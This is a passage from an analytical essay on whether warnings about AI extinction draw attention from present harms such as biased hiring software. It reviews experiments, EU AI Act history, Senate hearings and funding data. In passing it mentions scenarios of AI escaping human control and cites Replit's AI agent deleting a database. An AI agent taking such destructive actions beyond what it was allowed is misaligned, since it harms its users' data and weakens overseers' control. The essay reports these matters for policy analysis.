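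The results bear more directly on how soon someone might build a very capable AI. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) took METR's findings on Anthropic as strong evidence that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI faster and faster until it reaches superintelligence. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and a shortage of it could slow the process even if AI did all the thinking. He called an explosion "far from inevitable". Even if one happened, somebody would still have to show that the resulting system would want to take power and could do so, which time horizons and mathematical proofs don't measure.

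The results also don't show whether warnings sell AI. According to Novaknown, the Riemann proof became public the day after Anthropic's shares went on sale. A company that wanted the proof to raise the price of its offering would have published it before the sale. The proof could still have raised the share price afterwards. If it did, investors were responding to something Claude had done, and that effect would be hard to separate from the effect of anything Anthropic had said about extinction.

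## Do extinction warnings draw attention away from present harms?

Even an accurate warning can do harm if it takes time away from a more pressing problem. In 2023 many critics, including Whittaker, Bender and the editors of Nature, complained that extinction warnings were drawing attention away from AI's present harms. Neither they nor most of the people who disagreed offered much evidence.

### The proposed mechanism

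Critics argue that when executives and famous scientists talk about extinction, it diverts some of the limited time of legislatures, space in newspapers and money of foundations to a danger that may never arrive, and away from present harms such as biased hiring software, deepfakes and low pay for data workers. This suits AI companies if, as Calo argued, present harms would cost them more to address than a distant one. Richards and colleagues added that people take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so a topic that gets some attention tends to get more.

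The argument could fail at several points. Time spent on extinction might come at the expense of unrelated topics, such as tax policy or football, rather than other problems with AI. Extinction warnings might even draw attention to those problems, if someone who reads about a robot takeover then asks how the local hospital uses AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, examines whether each supposed effect exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it takes anything away from work on present harms. For example, investment in AI rose along with talk of extinction, but a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the rush to build more AI then made people more worried.

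A distant danger is a convenient topic for companies only as long as it doesn't lead to expensive rules of its own. California nearly adopted such rules with SB 1047, which OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed.

### The tobacco comparison and the EU AI Act

The fullest recent version of the charge comes from AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that follows automated decision-making in Europe. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, begins with a meeting of cigarette company executives in New York in December 1953. Scientists had found evidence that smoking was harmful, and the executives decided to ask for more research rather than attack the findings directly. Other industries later copied them. Kayser-Bril thinks AI companies have invented a new strategy, which is to talk about much larger future harms instead of casting doubt on present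 ones. He thinks this makes the present harms look small and suggests that only the companies can control what they have made. He notes that even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe.

He doesn't claim to know that anyone planned this. He thinks the executives more likely noticed that the story worked and kept telling it. This weakens the comparison with tobacco, because he can point to a meeting where the cigarette companies chose their strategy and has nothing similar for AI. By his own account, Meta and YouTube were still using the old strategy in court in March 2026, when their experts argued that the evidence was too weak to blame their products for addiction.

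Kayser-Bril's main example is the European Union's AI Act. He writes that politicians were focused on discrimination and deepfakes until the 2023 warnings drew their attention away. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement in a speech. She then praised voluntary rules in the United States, and "a few months later" pushed to weaken much of the Act.

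The Act's history doesn't fit this claim well, because the European Parliament asked for more protection against present harms while the extinction warnings were getting the most publicity. The Commission had proposed the Act in April 2021. In May 2023, some weeks after the pause letter, two parliamentary committees voted 84 to 7 for a stricter version, which included bans on biometric surveillance, emotion recognition and predictive policing, according to the Parliament's press release *AI Act*. The full Parliament adopted its position by 499 votes to 28 on 14 June, two weeks after the extinction statement. Mondaq's *European Parliament Adopts Negotiating Mandate on European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* notes that members had lengthened the lists of banned and high-risk uses and added rules for the large models behind chatbots.

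The speech also reads differently in full. After quoting the extinction statement in her *2023 State of the Union Address*, von der Leyen (2023) called the AI Act "a blueprint for the whole world" and urged the members to adopt it "as soon as possible". She mentioned the American companies' voluntary rules, but she wanted companies in Europe to follow the Act's principles voluntarily until it came into force.

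The Commission did propose weakening the Act on 19 November 2025, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). That was 26 months after the speech. The final version, which the Council approved in June 2026, delayed the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products. These rules cover uses such as hiring and credit, so the delay hurt the people Kayser-Bril is worried about. But in its announcement, the Council justified the changes by citing competitiveness and the need to simplify regulation, and traced them to two reports on the European economy. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* gives Parliament's explanation, that the necessary technical standards weren't ready. Neither explanation mentions extinction. The same law also addressed a present harm by banning AI systems that make sexual images of real people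 without their consent.

Concern about Europe's economy is enough to explain the delay, even if the extinction warnings had no effect. However, official reasons aren't always the real ones, and the Act might have been even stricter if nobody had mentioned extinction.

Kayser-Bril also writes that official documents from before 2023, such as American ones from 2016, never included the collapse of society among AI's risks. But a US government committee discussed the possibility in 2016. It described a scenario in which machines escape human control and people end up "extinct at worst". The committee concluded that such long-term concerns should have little effect on current policy, so Kayser-Bril is right that officials used to set the danger aside.

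### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about extinction makes people less worried about present harms. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments from 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

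Some participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as an existential threat. Others read five about immediate risks or five about benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the writing style would be the same across groups. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms and benefits, how likely each was within ten years, and how much each would matter.

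The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. They also made people think AI was slightly more capable of causing the immediate harms, by 0.18 points in February and 0.12 in June, although the June increase could easily be chance. If the headlines had distracted people from the immediate risks, those ratings should have fallen.

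One result did point towards distraction. In May, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate risks 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and testing that many will produce some effects by chance, so they corrected for it. The corrected P value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. In June the estimate was a rise of 0.11 points, which they couldn't distinguish from zero. Based on their P value, the June data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4.

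Differences between the May and June experiments may explain their different results. Half the May participants were British, and each May participant rated one randomly chosen statement about each kind of risk, whereas the June participants rated all of them. The fairest reading is that the headlines reduced concern about present harms only slightly, if at all.

"Do not distract" is therefore slightly stronger than the evidence supports. When the University of Zurich announced the study, Hoes said more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones. Some people who worry about extinction were less cautious. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites the study and says the distraction claim "simply is not true".

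### What the experiments leave out

The experiments tested whether extinction warnings distract the public, the version of the charge that critics cared about least. Hanna and Bender were mainly worried about lawmakers and regulators. A member of the public can rate many harms as very serious without choosing among them, but a senator who holds a hearing on superintelligence can't use that time for one on hiring software.

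The control group read nothing about AI, so comparing against it doesn't show what happens when a story about extinction replaces one about a faulty benefits system, as may happen in a real newspaper. Readers who never see the second story can't become concerned about the problem it covers. The effect of five headlines read in one sitting is also weak evidence about the effect of three years of them.

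*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, reaches a similar conclusion. According to the review, the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but the effects on funding, regulators and the political agenda are open questions. In support of the distraction concern, it cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can leave a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented.

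### Searches, grants and government policy

In December 2023 an analyst who works in AI governance, and is closer to the safety researchers than to their critics, looked for evidence of distraction outside the laboratory by estimating how Google searches for other topics changed with searches for existential risk. When searches for existential risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of their usual variation, searches for copyright fell by about 0.3 standard deviations. But searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded, rose by 0.3, and searches for Emily Bender rose by 0.4. Most of the other estimates were close to zero. The analyst admitted that the model probably left out other causes, which is a serious weakness in a year when public discussion of AI grew suddenly.

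The funding figures are easier to interpret. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after both warnings, it gave $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Its support for Gebru's institute, DAIR, rose from about $330,000 a year to $550,000. Both organisations might have received more without the talk of extinction, and foundations can take longer than a few months to change their plans. Still, Ford did not abandon either organisation's work on present harms in 2023.

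The evidence from government policy is mixed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. At the British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk and one with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The analyst counted this as some evidence for the critics. The organisers had said beforehand that they thought other international and national bodies were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation.

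The analyst's sympathies are a reason to check this evidence for choices that favour the analyst's own side, and a critic could reasonably ask for a longer list of organisations. But the analyst also reported the results that helped the other side.

### Legislators and journalists

Newer studies have looked directly at what legislators talk about. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed six US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach largely shares the critics' view of AI and agrees with them that the hearings neglected present harms. But extinction was not among the three themes that Leach found the senators taking up from the industry, which were that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that America must stay ahead of China.

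Stuart Russell, who signed both warnings, told the senators that AGI could be worth at least $14 quadrillion. Senator Richard Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, but he said a pause wasn't going to happen and compared the industry to a gold rush. If anything distracted these senators from biased software, it seems to have been promises of cured cancers more than fear of an AI takeover. The senators also discussed present harms, as two of the six hearings were about journalism and election deepfakes.

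Extinction hardly came up in the American states' reports on AI. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) studied all 18 reports that state AI committees had published. None discussed the risk of an AI pursuing its own goals against human wishes, although 48% of the research papers that the researchers used for comparison did. Discrimination or toxic content came up in 61% of the reports. The committees wrote about AI's benefits in more depth than its risks, much as the senators had. Since the committees never mentioned the risk of an AI pursuing its own goals, it is unlikely to have drawn attention away from other risks, at least in these reports.

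According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the British House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, though it didn't rule out a catastrophe.

News coverage gives the critics somewhat more support, but not consistently. Hoes and Gilardi cite a study of British headlines about ChatGPT as evidence that alarmist coverage often takes up existential themes. But *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that journalists focus more than academic researchers do on tangible harms to society, such as misuse and misinformation. In a sample of news from 27 countries, existential risks ranked fifth of six categories and environmental risks ranked last. The low ranking of environmental risks should bother critics who care about AI's energy use,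 but it doesn't show that coverage of extinction displaced coverage of those risks.

Some campaigners have concluded that warning of extinction is a poor way to get people's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such warnings have failed to mobilise the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect the danger to their own lives. They report that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, people who fear extinction have a practical reason to talk about present harms as well.

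### Data that could test the charge

Counting the topics legislators discussed doesn't show what they would have discussed if they hadn't heard extinction warnings. Researchers could estimate this better by recording how a committee divided its hearings, staff time and amendments before and after its members met people who warned of extinction. They could then compare the changes with those in a similar committee without such meetings. They could also randomly assign legislative staff to different briefings and ask them to divide a fixed number of hearing days among topics. Giving one topic more days would leave fewer for the others, a tradeoff that the ratings in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments didn't require.

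*Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) comes close to the kind of record needed to test whether extinction warnings draw attention away from present harms. It covers speeches about AI and work in 33 parliaments, and found that job losses and insecure incomes made up 53.1% of what members said about threats. Because it includes only speeches about work, it can't show how much time members spent on extinction, but the same method could be applied to everything they say about AI.

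To test whether extinction warnings draw funding and news coverage away from present harms, researchers could examine the stories editors dropped and the applications foundations rejected, along with the foundations' reasons, since published grants show only who succeeded. To test whether companies use the warnings to avoid regulation, researchers would need lobbying records and internal messages, which might show an executive raising extinction to change the subject from a bill on hiring software.

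### Policies that serve both purposes

The two sides often ask for the same laws. In 2023, the *Stochastic Parrots* authors agreed with several of the pause letter's recommendations. The American committee that dismissed long-term fears in 2016 thought the government's near-term policies should be almost exactly the same whether or not those fears were justified.

Outside audits are probably the clearest case of a measure that addresses both concerns. An auditor who can examine a company's models and records may find that a product discriminates or that it helps people build weapons. Either way, the company would prefer to check its own work. Several of the state committees also wanted risk assessments. Texas proposed requiring them for high-risk systems, and Illinois wanted companies to repeat them throughout a system's life.

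Documentation of training data and test results helps a hospital decide whether a sepsis alert will work on its patients, and helps a safety researcher judge whether a new model has abilities its developer didn't expect. Incident reports are also useful to both sides. Raji and colleagues needed a record of past failures, and a regulator worried about loss of control would want to hear about cases like Replit's AI agent deleting a database. The AI Act requires both providers of high-risk systems and developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents.

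Reducing present harms may also reduce the risk of extinction. Dori-Hacohen and her co-authors argued in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that existing AI can worsen threats such as nuclear war. If so, someone who cares only about human survival should still want to protect the supply of reliable information, because governments need it to manage a nuclear crisis.

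Work on present harms and work on catastrophic risks overlap, but they still compete for money and staff. Auditing a hiring program requires comparing how it treats different groups of applicants, while auditing a model for catastrophic risk may involve spending weeks trying to get it to break into a network. Few people are good at both. A regulator with twenty auditors would have to decide how many to assign to each.
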